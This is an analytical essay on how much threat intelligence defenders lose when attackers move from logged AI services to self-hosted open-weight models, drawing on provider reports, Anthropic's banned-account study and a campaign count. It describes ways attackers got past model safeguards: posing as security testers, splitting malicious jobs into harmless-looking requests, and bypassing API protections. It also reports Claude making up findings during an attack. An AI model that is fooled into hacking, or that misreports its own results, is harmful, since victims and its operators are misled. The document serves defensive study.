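# What defenders lose in threat intelligence as adversaries shift to open-weight models

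## How defenders learn what attackers do with AI

A hacker who asks ChatGPT to draft a phishing email leaves OpenAI with a record of the request, the answer and the account details, which the company's investigators can read. If the hacker instead runs a downloaded model on a private server, no AI company gets a record, though the email that reaches the victim may look the same. Much of what the public knows about attackers' use of AI comes from company records. If attackers move to downloaded models, defenders need to know how much of that knowledge they would lose and what could replace it.

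Threat intelligence is evidence about who attacks, how and with what tools, which defenders use to prepare. Analysts recognise attackers largely by their habits, such as registering web domains in a particular way or reusing a piece of malware. These habits are called tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs). Analysts use TTPs and other clues for attribution, which means judging which person, group or state is behind an activity. Their confidence in these judgements varies, and they can seldom prove them.

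People can use a closed AI model, such as Anthropic's Claude, only through a service run by its developer or a licensed partner. They reach it through a chat page or an API, which lets software send requests to a model on someone else's servers. Anyone can download the trained parameters (the "weights") of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen or DeepSeek's R1, and run it on suitable hardware. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) distinguishes these from open-source models in the strict sense, whose developers also release the training data and code. Most open-weight models don't meet that stricter definition, but the weights alone are enough to run a model privately.

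Most people who run a model on their own computer use a local runner, a program such as Ollama or GPT4All that loads a downloaded model and lets the user talk to it. The runner is not a model, so defenders who learn that an attacker had Ollama installed cannot tell from that alone which model the attacker used.

Open-weight models are a serious alternative to closed ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that the best closed models led open-weight ones by less than a year on prominent benchmarks. Developers also cannot recall a model once it has been downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has more than three million downloads a month. OpenAI has no way to withdraw those copies, although it could withdraw a faulty update to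 ChatGPT.

### Five ways to reach a model

Casper and colleagues write that the developer of a closed model controls the API, so it can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and enforce its rules, whereas open-weight models "generally cannot be centrally monitored". Hosted models can be an exception. Many people who use an open-weight model send their prompts to a company's server, as they would with a closed model, and that company can keep logs.

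| Way of reaching the model | Who holds the logs | Does anyone publish from them? |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model, through its developer | The developer | Yes: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish selected cases |
| Open-weight model, through its developer's own API | The developer | DeepSeek, the best-documented case, discloses no policy for reporting misuse and no enforcement figures |
| Open-weight model, through a third-party host | The host, if it keeps prompts | Little or nothing is public |
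| Self-hosted model, on a machine the attacker owns, rents or has taken over | The attacker's machine, or nobody | Only if investigators get hold of the machine |
| Stolen or hijacked access to someone else's account | Whoever runs the model, under the victim's name | Sometimes: Anthropic has published such cases |

A headline that hackers "used DeepSeek" fits three of these rows. The prompts may be with a company under Chinese law, with a hosting firm that might be subject to a court in a friendly country, or on the hacker's own disk. Using an open-weight model doesn't always mean running it locally, and reports on real attacks often don't make clear whether the attacker did.

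A developer can know a lot about how people use its service without the public learning any of it, and DeepSeek is an example. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from Stanford CRFM, a Stanford University research centre that scores AI developers on disclosure, quotes the company's policies. DeepSeek may collect prompts, uploaded files, chat history, IP addresses and device identifiers, and it uses these identifiers to recognise a user across devices. It reserves the right to ban accounts, keep the records and report users to the authorities. Such records would be very useful to an investigator. The centre gave DeepSeek credit for describing how it enforces its rules, but zero for a policy on reporting misuse incidents and zero for enforcement statistics.

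In the opinion article *Dark models*, Lee (2026) goes further and claims that the companies behind Chinese models do not report criminal use of their products at all. The Stanford scores are consistent with that claim but do not prove it for every firm. The US government also cannot easily ask these companies about such use. In *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts With Knowing They’re Happening*, Egan and Nie (2026) point out that it receives some kinds of information from American laboratories but has no comparable relationship with Chinese ones.

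Public evidence is scarcest for third-party hosts, the companies that run other developers' open-weight models and charge for each request. A host has to process every prompt and so could record it, but outsiders mostly cannot tell whether it does, how long it keeps the records, or whether anybody searches them for attacks. Microsoft is an exception, at least in its stated policy. *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) commits the company to acting against state hackers and criminal syndicates found on any of its AI services, and to describing that action publicly where appropriate. Read literally, this covers the open-weight models that Microsoft hosts in its cloud.

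With a self-hosted model, no such company exists. De Gregorio expects attribution to suffer because activity goes unrecorded and the user can switch off identifying features such as watermarks, the statistical patterns that let a detector recognise a model's output. Preparations are sometimes still visible. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes hackers who used ChatGPT while setting up their infrastructure, including local installations of models such as DeepSeek. OpenAI could see them building the private system but not what they typed into it afterwards.

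Stolen access does leave a log, but under the wrong name. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a thief can sell an AI key (the password-like code that lets software use a paid account), use it for computing power at someone else's expense, or use it as cover, since the activity appears to come from the key's owner. One hacktivist ran a campaign against European political parties and media for a month entirely on stolen keys. Affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters used a single victim's key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic did find these operations, which suggests that theft delays and complicates an investigation more than it prevents one. The same report describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap "Claude" access but silently passed its customers' requests to some other model, so even the user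 may be wrong about which row of the table applies.

### Six sources of evidence

Provider logs are one of several sources of information on how attackers use AI. The June 2026 essay *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* lists six and considers how informative each one is, whether it will last, and who controls it.

Some of the six measure what AI could do for an attacker, regardless of what attackers are doing. Capability tests are the clearest example. Evaluators give models hacking tasks under controlled conditions, and in about two years these tasks have grown from multiple-choice questions to long autonomous attacks on simulated networks. Analysts can compare the scores across models. However, new models soon solve even the hardest tests, and real networks are messier than simulated ones and have people defending them.

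Defenders' own use of AI provides similar evidence, because finding an unknown software flaw takes much the same skill for attackers and defenders. When Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found hundreds of vulnerabilities in well-defended code, many observers concluded that attackers could use AI to find such flaws too. But companies choose what to announce, and observers disagreed about Anthropic's motives and the importance of the flaws.

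Anyone can also study the attack tools that programmers publish openly, such as PentestGPT and HexStrike-AI, which criminals use in real attacks. Defenders can learn from these tools the minimum that attackers can do, but little about the upper limit, because capable groups probably have better tools of their own and the maker of HexStrike-AI withheld parts of it for fear of helping attackers.

Underground forums bring defenders closer to actual attackers, because criminals there trade tools and argue about which models are worth using. Dupont and colleagues, whose work the essay cites, collected such conversations from January to July 2025 and found considerable scepticism about AI, though the essay warns that this finding has probably aged. Skilled state hackers rarely talk on these forums, and sellers lie about their products. In 2025, De Gregorio listed Xanthorox, a hacking assistant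 sold underground, among models built for attack and designed to run on private infrastructure. Google reported in February 2026 that it actually relied on commercial APIs whose safeguards its makers had bypassed. An analyst who believed the sellers would have assumed that no outside company could see Xanthorox's prompts, when they were passing through companies able to log them.

Incident forensics examines what real attacks leave behind. Some malware contains direct evidence of AI use. The LAMEHUG program, for example, sends questions to a language model during the attack. System logs may show commands arriving faster than a human could type them. Investigators occasionally get into the attacker's own machines, as the firm Gambit Security did when it recovered one attacker's instructions and project files for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Without such evidence, it is hard to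 establish that AI was involved and harder to identify the model. Only the victim and its hired investigators hold the evidence, and most attacks never become public. The essay cites a US Justice Department finding that just 15% of cybercrime reaches law enforcement. According to Egan and Nie, the US government has no systematic way to tell whether an attack depended on new AI capabilities or on conventional methods.

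The essay rates provider logs as the clearest and most detailed of the six sources. They also have the most obvious gap, because they don't cover self-hosted models at all. An attacker who spreads the work over several companies' models leaves each company with only a fragment of the activity, and the companies share findings only when they choose to. The essay predicts that attackers will drift away from closed models' APIs if any one of three things happens: open-weight models become about as cost-effective, safeguards on closed models become too strict to work around, or most attacks turn out not to need the best model. This prediction is based on attackers' incentives, and the essay gives no count of attackers who have moved.

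### What only the provider can see

The first large public disclosure from provider logs shows why analysts value those logs. On 14 February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI published paired reports on five state-linked groups that had used OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) named two groups linked to China and one each to Iran, North Korea and Russia, and said the company had closed their accounts. Microsoft supplied the technical detail and a list of nine AI-related techniques, so that other defenders could use the same terms for what they saw.

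Several of the observations concern activity that came before an attack or without one. Forest Blizzard, a unit of Russian military intelligence, asked about satellite communication protocols and radar imaging, which Microsoft thought might relate to military operations in Ukraine. No victim's network would have recorded those questions. The North Korean group Emerald Sleet looked for think tanks and experts on North Korea, and drafted text probably meant for phishing them. Those searches could give defenders something close to a target list before the group sends its first email.

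Logs also record failed attempts. The Chinese group Salmon Typhoon asked a model for help with code that looked malicious, and the model declined. A refused request produces no malware to analyze, so without the log the attempt would have left no trace outside the group.

The leads, however, came from Microsoft, which was tracking more than 300 groups. It gathered observations from infrastructure it already knew belonged to attackers and passed them to OpenAI, which could look for misuse on its own platform. Older tracing methods found the hackers, and the logs then showed what they wanted. If the five groups had run their own models, Microsoft could still have traced the infrastructure, but OpenAI would have had no logs of their activity to search. Providers still work partly this way. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists outside intelligence partners and public sources among the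 origins of its leads, along with its own detection tools.

Defenders can also use logs to link accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that started with some AI-generated social media posts and led to a cluster of ChatGPT accounts promoting the International Burke Institute, which presented itself as an expert community based in Israel. The accounts originated in Russia, which the operators had tried to hide.

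A provider can also act on what it reads. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude against roughly 30 organisations. Over the next ten days, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, investigators mapped the operation, banned accounts as they found them, and warned affected organisations. They confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. A banned attacker can return under another name, so a ban may only delay the attacker. The warnings are arguably more useful, because they reach organisations that may not know they have been targeted. Egan and Nie stress that Anthropic caught the group only because it was on Anthropic's platform. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) counts monitoring and the power to revoke accounts among the advantages of proprietary models,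 and nobody can revoke access to a downloaded copy.

### Public reporting since 2024

Regular reporting grew out of the February 2024 disclosure. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) followed in May and extended the practice from hacking to propaganda. Google published its first analysis of misuse in January 2025. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) updated it in November and reported malware that uses AI to change its behaviour mid-attack. Anthropic issued reports in March, August and November 2025. Its *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) followed in June 2026 and analysed 832 banned accounts. OpenAI's latest report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, came out in October 2026 and covers influence campaigns from Russia and Iran.

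In 2024 OpenAI judged that its models gave hackers "only limited, incremental capabilities". But in September 2026 Anthropic reported that in most of the hacking operations it described, AI had carried out or coordinated the work directly, while people chose the targets and reviewed the results.

Google has an advantage over the other two because it owns Mandiant, a firm that investigates break-ins for the victims. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on those investigations and on data from Gemini, Google's closed model, so Google can sometimes compare what an attacker asked for with what happened on the victim's network. If attackers switch from Gemini to a downloaded model, Google still has the evidence from the victim's network but loses the record of what the attacker asked for.

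All three companies report mainly on their own closed models, and each picks its cases. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel ones, and that they are not typical. The reports are therefore good evidence that a method exists but poor evidence of how common it is. It is also hard to infer trends from them. A drop in published cases next year could mean fewer attacks, better concealment, or attackers switching to models these companies don't run.

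## What one company's logs showed: 832 banned Claude accounts

Most threat reports describe a few striking cases, but *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) counts attack methods across hundreds of accounts. The three Anthropic employees examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and recorded which methods each had used Claude for. Anthropic banned other accounts that year, but the team chose these because it knew enough about their activity to classify it.

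For each account, the team summarised the activity, identified the methods used, and matched them to entries in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour run by the American non-profit MITRE. ATT&CK divides behaviour into 14 tactics, which are an attacker's aims at different stages, such as getting in or avoiding detection. Under each tactic, it lists techniques for achieving that aim. Every technique has an ID number, so analysts at different companies can record the same behaviour in the same way.

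The result was 13,873 observations covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques. The median account used 16 techniques, close to the mean of 16.7 observations per account (13,873 / 832). Each observation therefore seems to mean that an account used a technique at least once, regardless of how often.

### Mostly preparation

On 574 of the accounts (69%), users had Claude help them build their own tools before an attack, which ATT&CK calls "develop capabilities". On 560 of those, they were writing malware. Users wanted help disguising code or files on about 65% of all the accounts, and wanted to disable or get around security software on 55%. On 84% of the accounts, they sought at least one method of avoiding detection.

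Far fewer accounts used Claude for the stages after a network break-in. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means going from the first compromised machine to others on the same network, for example by logging in with stolen passwords. Attacks on cloud infrastructure, which are common in real intrusions, were also rare among these accounts. These counts could understate how often attackers use AI after a break-in, because attackers may have used another company's model or Claude may have refused more often.

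The mix of techniques shifted slightly between the first and second six months. Account discovery (finding valid user accounts inside a compromised system) rose 8.9% and automated data theft rose 6.2%, while capability development fell 12% and phishing fell 8.6%. Guru and colleagues interpret these changes as attackers taking AI deeper into their operations, though the most common techniques stayed much the same.

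According to Anthropic, the least skilled people in the sample used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Analysts have often treated a wide range of techniques as a sign of a skilled, well-funded group. But if a beginner with Claude can use almost as many techniques as an expert, the number of techniques is a poor clue to who is attacking.

### How the risk score works

The team also gave each account a score from 0 to 100, which it calls the AI Risk Enablement Score. Guru and colleagues add up three parts:

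risk = threat (0–35) + vulnerability (0–35) + impact (0–30)

Threat covers how clearly the person means harm, how skilled they are, how they try to avoid detection, and any other intelligence about them. Vulnerability refers to the AI model, not the victim. It covers how far the model could help with the requested harm and how easily the interface lets the user automate it, so the API and Claude Code score higher than the chat page. Impact covers the actual or potential consequences, as judged by Anthropic's automated classifiers and investigators.

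Security risk formulas traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact. This works for predicting whether an attack will succeed, because an attack missing an essential ingredient will fail. Anthropic wanted to know which accounts deserve attention, so it added the scores instead. If someone plainly means harm and has got working malware out of Claude, but has no known victim, the hypothetical scores might be 30, 25 and 0. Multiplying them gives zero, while adding them gives 55. Adding also flags an inexperienced user who has no bad intent but accidentally produces a self-spreading exploit.

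A high score therefore marks a worrying case, but as Guru and colleagues say, it does not mean that an attack worked or probably will. The score reflects the model as well as the attacker, because vulnerability depends on what the model can do. The same person making the same requests might score higher after Anthropic releases a stronger Claude. Claude itself grades the user's technical skill from the prompts and the tools used.

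The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample, and lateral movement predicted a high score better than any other technique. The scoring rules may explain some of this link, since somebody moving through a real network is likely to collect impact points. Guru and colleagues did check for this kind of circularity with technical skill, by removing skill from the score and comparing it with the remainder. The correlation was only 0.28, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect match.

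The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second six months.

### GTG-1002, seen from Anthropic's side

The Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic caught in September 2025, which it calls GTG-1002, received the maximum risk score of 100. It used 30 ATT&CK techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk ones. The group stood out because it had Claude carry out one stage of an attack after another, a behavior that has no entry in ATT&CK.

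Anthropic could describe how the operators and Claude divided the work because it had the operators' requests. The operators chose the targets and built a framework around Claude Code, which they connected to standard open-source security testing tools. Claude then mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours before a person spent two to ten minutes reading its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude logged into a database with stolen credentials, extracted password hashes, created a backdoor account and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. That took two to six hours, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results and approving what to take.

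People also decided whether Claude could use stolen credentials to move further into a network. Anthropic estimates that each campaign needed perhaps four to six important human decisions. Claude kept written records throughout, which let operators resume an attack after a break or hand it to a colleague. Anthropic found signs that the group passed its access to other teams after the first stage.

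A victim with good records could have reconstructed many of the individual actions, because the tools were familiar and stolen logins leave traces. It could not have learned that the operators had posed as employees of a security firm carrying out a test, that one framework was working on several targets in parallel, or how often Claude misled the operators. Claude sometimes reported credentials that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results. The victim's logs would show an attempt to use a made-up password only as a failed login.

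### The dispute over autonomy

Anthropic's best-known claim about GTG-1002 is that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic based this on the volume, speed and pattern of requests. Far more data went into Claude than text came out, which fits a model analysing stolen files better than one explaining things to a person. At the peak there were thousands of requests, often several per second, which is too fast for a human typist. Anthropic's first announcement wrongly said thousands per second, and the company corrected it the next day. But speed alone doesn't yield a percentage. A ten-minute decision about which company to break into may matter more than four hours of scanning, and there is no agreed unit for comparing them.

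Outside experts were sceptical at the time. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group asked why models would do what attackers want 90% of the time when everyone else gets flattery, refusals and nonsense. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, said the attackers weren't inventing anything new. The article also pointed to the low success rate and asked whether older methods would have worked better.

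Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* quotes academics who disagreed about what mattered. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, thought the attacks themselves were trivial but the AI-driven coordination was new and frightening. Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen considered the operation a hybrid, closer to advanced automation than to real autonomy, and thought existing scripts could have been similarly efficient.

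The general doubt that models could chain together a complex attack with so little help looks much weaker now. By 2025, CyberScoop noted, researchers at New York University had used a public version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting GTG-1002's methods among every class of attacker it investigated, and anyone could download much of the necessary framework.

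Outsiders cannot check the 80 to 90% figure, because only Anthropic has the logs. Its 13-page report on the campaign gives no IP addresses, malware fingerprints or other technical indicators that another security team could search for in its own records. Jacob Klein of Anthropic also told CyberScoop that he could not divulge all the evidence pointing to China, so outsiders have to take part of the attribution on trust too.

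### How the data reached Verizon

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), one of the security industry's standard reference works, also included figures from Anthropic. Anthropic supplied an earlier version of its dataset, which covered 793 accounts and eleven months of activity. The report analyses more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, using data from Verizon's own investigators and from police forces, forensic firms, insurers and others.

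Verizon could then compare what attackers asked an AI for with what happened to victims. Phishing made up 44% of the methods of getting into a network that attackers worked on with Claude. Yet phishing accounted for 16% of the breaches in Verizon's data, the same as the year before. AI may be making phishing emails easier to write without making them work better against organisations. The comparison is loose because Verizon's breaches run from November 2024 to October 2025 and Anthropic's accounts from March 2025 to February 2026, an overlap of only eight months. Verizon also leaves out fraud against individuals, where better-written messages might be more effective.

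Exploiting software flaws made up 32% of the AI-assisted entry methods. In Verizon's data, the share of breaches that began this way rose from 20% to 31% in a year, making it the most common way in. Verizon calls the combination concerning but does not claim that AI caused the rise.

To check whether AI was helping attackers do unusual things, Verizon also counted how many known malicious programs or hacking tools in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue already used each technique. The median was 55, and less than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none. So attackers were mostly using Claude for things defenders already know how to detect. The test only covers techniques listed in ATT&CK, so it misses the coordination that made GTG-1002 unusual. Verizon warned that its conclusion might be out of date by publication.

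Verizon's summary of key findings states that "the median threat actor" used AI for 15 techniques, but it leaves out that all of these actors had banned Claude accounts. Someone who reads only the summary would take the figure to describe hackers in general.

### Is the risk really rising?

Verizon also reported that less than 1% of the 793 accounts were rated high or critical risk. The June study covers one more month, so its exact figure may differ, but nearly all of the rise from 33% to 56% must come from accounts rated medium where earlier ones had been rated low. The change in scores is real, but it doesn't reflect a surge of attackers like GTG-1002.

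Better detection could explain part of the change, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. Verizon lists the number of detection hits among the signals behind each rating, so if Anthropic's detectors became more sensitive, an account could score higher without its owner doing anything new. Guru and colleagues reply that the requests themselves changed, with more about work inside networks. But detectors that got better at spotting such work would produce the same shift.

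Guru and colleagues conclude that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but a percentage of 832 selected accounts can't establish that. They would need at least the total number of bans and of Claude users in each half of the year, which they don't give. Even then, one person or group may hold several accounts. The selection probably also inflates the median of 16 techniques, because an account banned after two malicious questions would leave too little to classify.

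This data covers only Anthropic's customers, so an attacker who planned a phishing campaign with ChatGPT and wrote malware with Claude would appear in it only as a malware writer. OpenAI and Google publish their own threat reports, but an outsider can't match the accounts in those reports to Anthropic's anonymised ones.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the story. It sells AI for cyber defence and, in its reports on attacks, recommends that security teams use more of it. Frightening accounts of what Claude can do also help to advertise it. But the company has published embarrassing details too, including that Claude broke into government agencies and made up some of its findings.

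### If the 832 had run their own models

The people behind all 832 accounts could plausibly have made the same requests to open-weight models on their own machines. The International AI Safety Report found that the best open-weight models trail closed ones by less than a year on benchmarks. If that gap holds in practice, attackers can now download a model roughly as capable as the Claude that GTG-1002 used in September 2025. Benchmarks may overstate what these models can do, though, because a long attack on a real network is harder to test.

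| What Anthropic saw | What would vanish | What victims' records would still show |
|---|---|---|
| 560 accounts writing malware | Drafts, failures, programs nobody used, and usually the proof that AI helped | Malware that attackers deployed and someone caught |
| 84% working on avoiding detection | The versions they tried and threw away | The final version, if anything detected it |
| Phishing | Target research and unsent drafts | The emails that arrived |
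| 54 accounts using AI for lateral movement | The instructions, and the model's part in the work | Logins, stolen credentials in use, connections between machines |
| GTG-1002's division of labour | Who decided what, and how long people spent on it | Bursts of activity too fast for a person, which ordinary scripts also produce |
| One group attacking about 30 organisations | The link between the victims, and Anthropic's warnings to them | Separate intrusions, until investigators compare them and find shared servers or tools |
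| Risk scores for each account | Most evidence of intent, and the model's contribution | The damage from attacks that someone discovered |

Defenders lose the most intelligence about the early stages of an attack. Of the banned accounts, 69% used Claude to build tools, the stage where victims' records are least useful because there may be no victim yet. Those records are most useful for studying lateral movement, which only 6.5% of the accounts used Claude for.

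Investigators who work from the victim's side already have this problem. The security firm Sophos (2026) reports that AI assistance is often invisible in telemetry, the activity data that security software collects. In one case, Sophos could prove that an attacker had used AI, but only because the attacker's development framework was on a device it could examine.

Defenders can still find a lot without a provider's help. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers a Russian espionage group that infected travellers' devices through hotel Wi-Fi, a method Microsoft had already described in July under the name CaptiveCrunch. Victims would have seen only that the malware kept changing, but Anthropic could see from its logs that the group's AI agents were checking whether security products had detected it and, if so, rebuilding it until they no longer did.

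## How much public knowledge comes from AI companies: a count of 24 campaigns

Estimating how much of the whole public record depends on logs like Anthropic's requires cases from many sources, with a note on how anyone knew that AI was involved. The closest thing to such a list is in *FragBench* (Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues, 2026), a study of attackers who break a malicious job into harmless-looking requests and spread them over separate chats. *FragBench* bases its tests on 24 real campaigns, taken mostly from published threat reports, and grades the evidence that the attackers used a language model.

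In 13 of the 24 campaigns counted, someone directly observed the attackers using a model. In another five, the reporting company inferred that they used one, or researchers saw model use only in a malicious program that nobody had found in a real attack. Model use is unconfirmed in the other six.

### Sorting the 24

Mehta and colleagues count AI use as "directly observed" in 13 of the 24 campaigns (54%). They include a campaign if the use appears in a provider's records or if malware from a real attack contains calls to a model, so the share known from provider records can't be read from that figure. Their appendix gives the source and the AI product for most of the campaigns, which is enough to separate the two kinds of evidence.

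| Evidence that attackers used AI | Campaigns | Number | Share of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider logs | GTG-1002, GTG-2002, a ransomware seller, North Korean job fraud, ScopeCreep, Russian malware developers, False Witness, UNC2970 | 8 | 33% |
| Model calls in malware | PROMPTSTEAL, HONESTCUE, QUIETVAULT | 3 | 13% |
| Other direct evidence | ClickFix scams on AI chat sites, Jasper Sleet | 2 | 8% |
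| Inferred, or in a program never seen in use | COINBAIT, Coral Sleet, Tycoon2FA, PROMPTFLUX, MalTerminal | 5 | 21% |
| Unconfirmed | Two ransomware attacks, a generic network-mapping exercise, two sets of fraud statistics, the market for criminal chatbots | 6 | 25% |

Anthropic, OpenAI or Google reported all eight campaigns in the top row, which involved those companies' own models. In GTG-2002, for example, one person used Claude Code to extort 17 organisations and to work out how much ransom each might pay. The Russian malware developers in OpenAI's October 2025 report were trying to refine remote-access programs and password stealers, according to SiliconANGLE's summary, *OpenAI details expanding efforts to disrupt malicious use of AI* (2025).

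Two of the 13 don't fit the paper's definition of direct observation well. ClickFix scammers, who trick people into running malicious commands, put their instructions on trusted AI chat sites. Jasper Sleet, a North Korean group whose members get remote IT jobs under false identities, used face-swapping software and AI-generated personas, and the evidence for that comes from Microsoft.

The rows can also overlap. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*, the program HONESTCUE requests malicious code from Gemini while running, so Google may have logs of those requests as well as the program itself.

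With only 24 cases, chance matters a lot. The usual 95% margin around 54% is 1.96 × √(0.54 × 0.46 / 24), or about 20 percentage points either way. A standard correction for small samples (Wilson's method) gives a range of 35% to 72%. The same method gives these results for provider logs:

| Calculation | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Provider logs, out of all 24 campaigns | 33% | 18% to 53% |
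| Provider logs, out of the 13 with directly observed AI use | 62% | 36% to 82% |

The 62% figure is the better answer to how the public knows that attackers used AI. Including the six unconfirmed entries lowers the share, but several of them aren't known cases of AI use. The two ransomware attacks, on the pharmacy chain London Drugs and the utility Nova Scotia Power, are in the collection as test material, and nobody has claimed that either involved AI.

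The appendix also has a longer list of 27 reports that mention AI, some of which Mehta and colleagues did not turn into tests. They mark 18 of these as directly observed, and 13 of those 18 (72%) rest on provider logs.

### Why the list is lopsided

The intervals account only for chance variation, but Mehta and colleagues did not choose the campaigns at random. They searched for attacks that probably involved AI, in reports by organisations they considered reputable. Nineteen of the 24 campaigns come from reports by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of which run AI services. Only two come from independent security firms' research teams, SentinelLABS and Unit 42. A list built mainly from AI companies' reports will make those companies seem essential to public knowledge of such attacks.

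The collection's purpose also affected its contents. Mehta and colleagues used only the parts of each attack that they could easily describe to a single AI agent, so attacks that do not break down into prompts would have been less useful to them. The sources also end in April 2026, so the list misses several discoveries made later that year without provider logs.

Other problems make provider logs look less important than they are. The list gives every campaign equal weight, although the report on GTG-1002 contains far more about how attackers work than a statistic about phishing does. Companies also publish very little of what they see. For example, Anthropic studied 832 banned accounts from a single year, but the list has only four Anthropic campaigns.

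The classification is based on which evidence established the use of AI, not on who first noticed the attacker. Anthropic also follows up outside leads, so even a case in the top row may have begun with one rather than in the logs.

Tests that Mehta and colleagues built from the list also suggest that logs are hard to replace. The researchers disguised malicious requests until an AI safety check that judged each one separately passed nearly all of them. Detectors that looked for connections across many sessions still found the malicious activity, with F1 scores of 0.88 to 0.96 (F1 penalises both missed attacks and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). An AI wrote the harmless sessions used for comparison, so attacks may be harder to detect in real traffic. Running these detectors requires all of a user's sessions, and when a model is self-hosted, usually only the attacker has them.

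### Google's mixed sources

Google's AI threat trackers partly avoid the problem of one-sided sources, because Google Threat Intelligence Group, which publishes them, can combine Gemini's logs and Mandiant's investigations with its own research into malware and attackers' servers. It published the first tracker in November 2025 and four more in February, May, September and November 2026.

The reports don't label each case with its source, but the May 2026 report has enough detail for a rough count. The table below lists each use of AI by attackers that was new in that report and described separately. A case belongs under "Gemini logs" if Google Threat Intelligence Group names Gemini as the tool or describes the attackers' prompts, and under "code" if the evidence is malware or an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw).

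| Main evidence | Cases in the May 2026 report | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini logs, stated or implied | UNC2814's research into router flaws, APT45's bulk testing of exploits, APT27's relay-network software, requests for companies' staff hierarchies, an attempt to identify a target's computer, influence operators' requests | 6 |
| Code | PROMPTSPY, CANFAIL, LONGSTREAM, an exploit that bypasses two-factor login | 4 |
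| Public web | Operation Overload's cloned voices | 1 |
| Not stated | A collection of old software flaws fed to a model, experiments with the agent tool OpenClaw, AI-run scanning of two Asian companies, UNC6201's and UNC5673's tools for obtaining AI accounts | 5 |

At least 6 of the 16 cases (38%) came from Gemini logs. If all five unexplained cases did too, the share would be 69%. Google could narrow that range considerably by adding a few words to its description of each case.

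In some of the Gemini cases, Google could see plans that were otherwise hard to detect. APT27, a group linked to China, used Gemini to help write software to manage a network of relays, which attackers use to hide where their traffic comes from. The software supported mobile Wi-Fi devices and routers, and it sent traffic through three relays, while an ordinary VPN typically uses one. Google's analysts could work out the network's probable purpose from these details, whereas a victim would have seen only an attack from a home internet connection.

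Code can show that attackers used AI, but it usually reveals less about how they used it. The criminals behind the two-factor exploit planned to use it on a large scale. Google Threat Intelligence Group has high confidence that an AI model helped them, because the script contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. CANFAIL, malware aimed at Ukrainian organisations, had comments marking which parts of its code did nothing. LONGSTREAM, used in the same Russian-linked activity, checked the computer's daylight-saving setting 32 times, apparently to pad the program with innocent-looking activity.

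These clues would be just as visible if an attacker had run an open-weight model on their own hardware, but they generally don't show which model was used. Google did not believe that the criminals had used Gemini for the two-factor exploit, and it did not name another model. Attackers can also edit the code, and some human programmers write textbook-style comments. There is similar uncertainty about the phishing kit COINBAIT. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports that the kit shows signs of having been made with the app-building service Lovable.

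Logs can expose influence operations, but they don't capture all of them. In its logs, Google saw people from Russia, Iran, China and Saudi Arabia ask for articles, images and coding help, but it never found the resulting material in circulation. Without the logs, the public would know nothing of those attempts. Google's analysts found videos from Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign, on the open internet rather than in logs. They suspected voice cloning because the fake narration closely matched real journalists' voices.

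Mandiant's break-in investigations contributed no clear case of attackers using AI to the May count. The May report uses those investigations in its account of TeamPCP, a criminal group that planted password-stealing code in popular software packages, but the table omits the group because it was attacking AI software and its users. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) has a similar gap. It draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025, but its foreword cites Google Threat Intelligence Group's reporting for its points about attackers' use of AI.

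### Discoveries on attackers' servers

Later in 2026, some of Google's most important findings came from servers that attackers had left exposed. According to CyberInsider, the September tracker describes a command-and control server, which an attacker uses to direct an operation. It ran an AI scouting system called Recon, which could organise and check more than 23,800 stolen passwords, keys and other secrets. At that point, Google had not seen attackers use AI to handle the whole process of finding and exploiting unknown flaws in real targets without human help.

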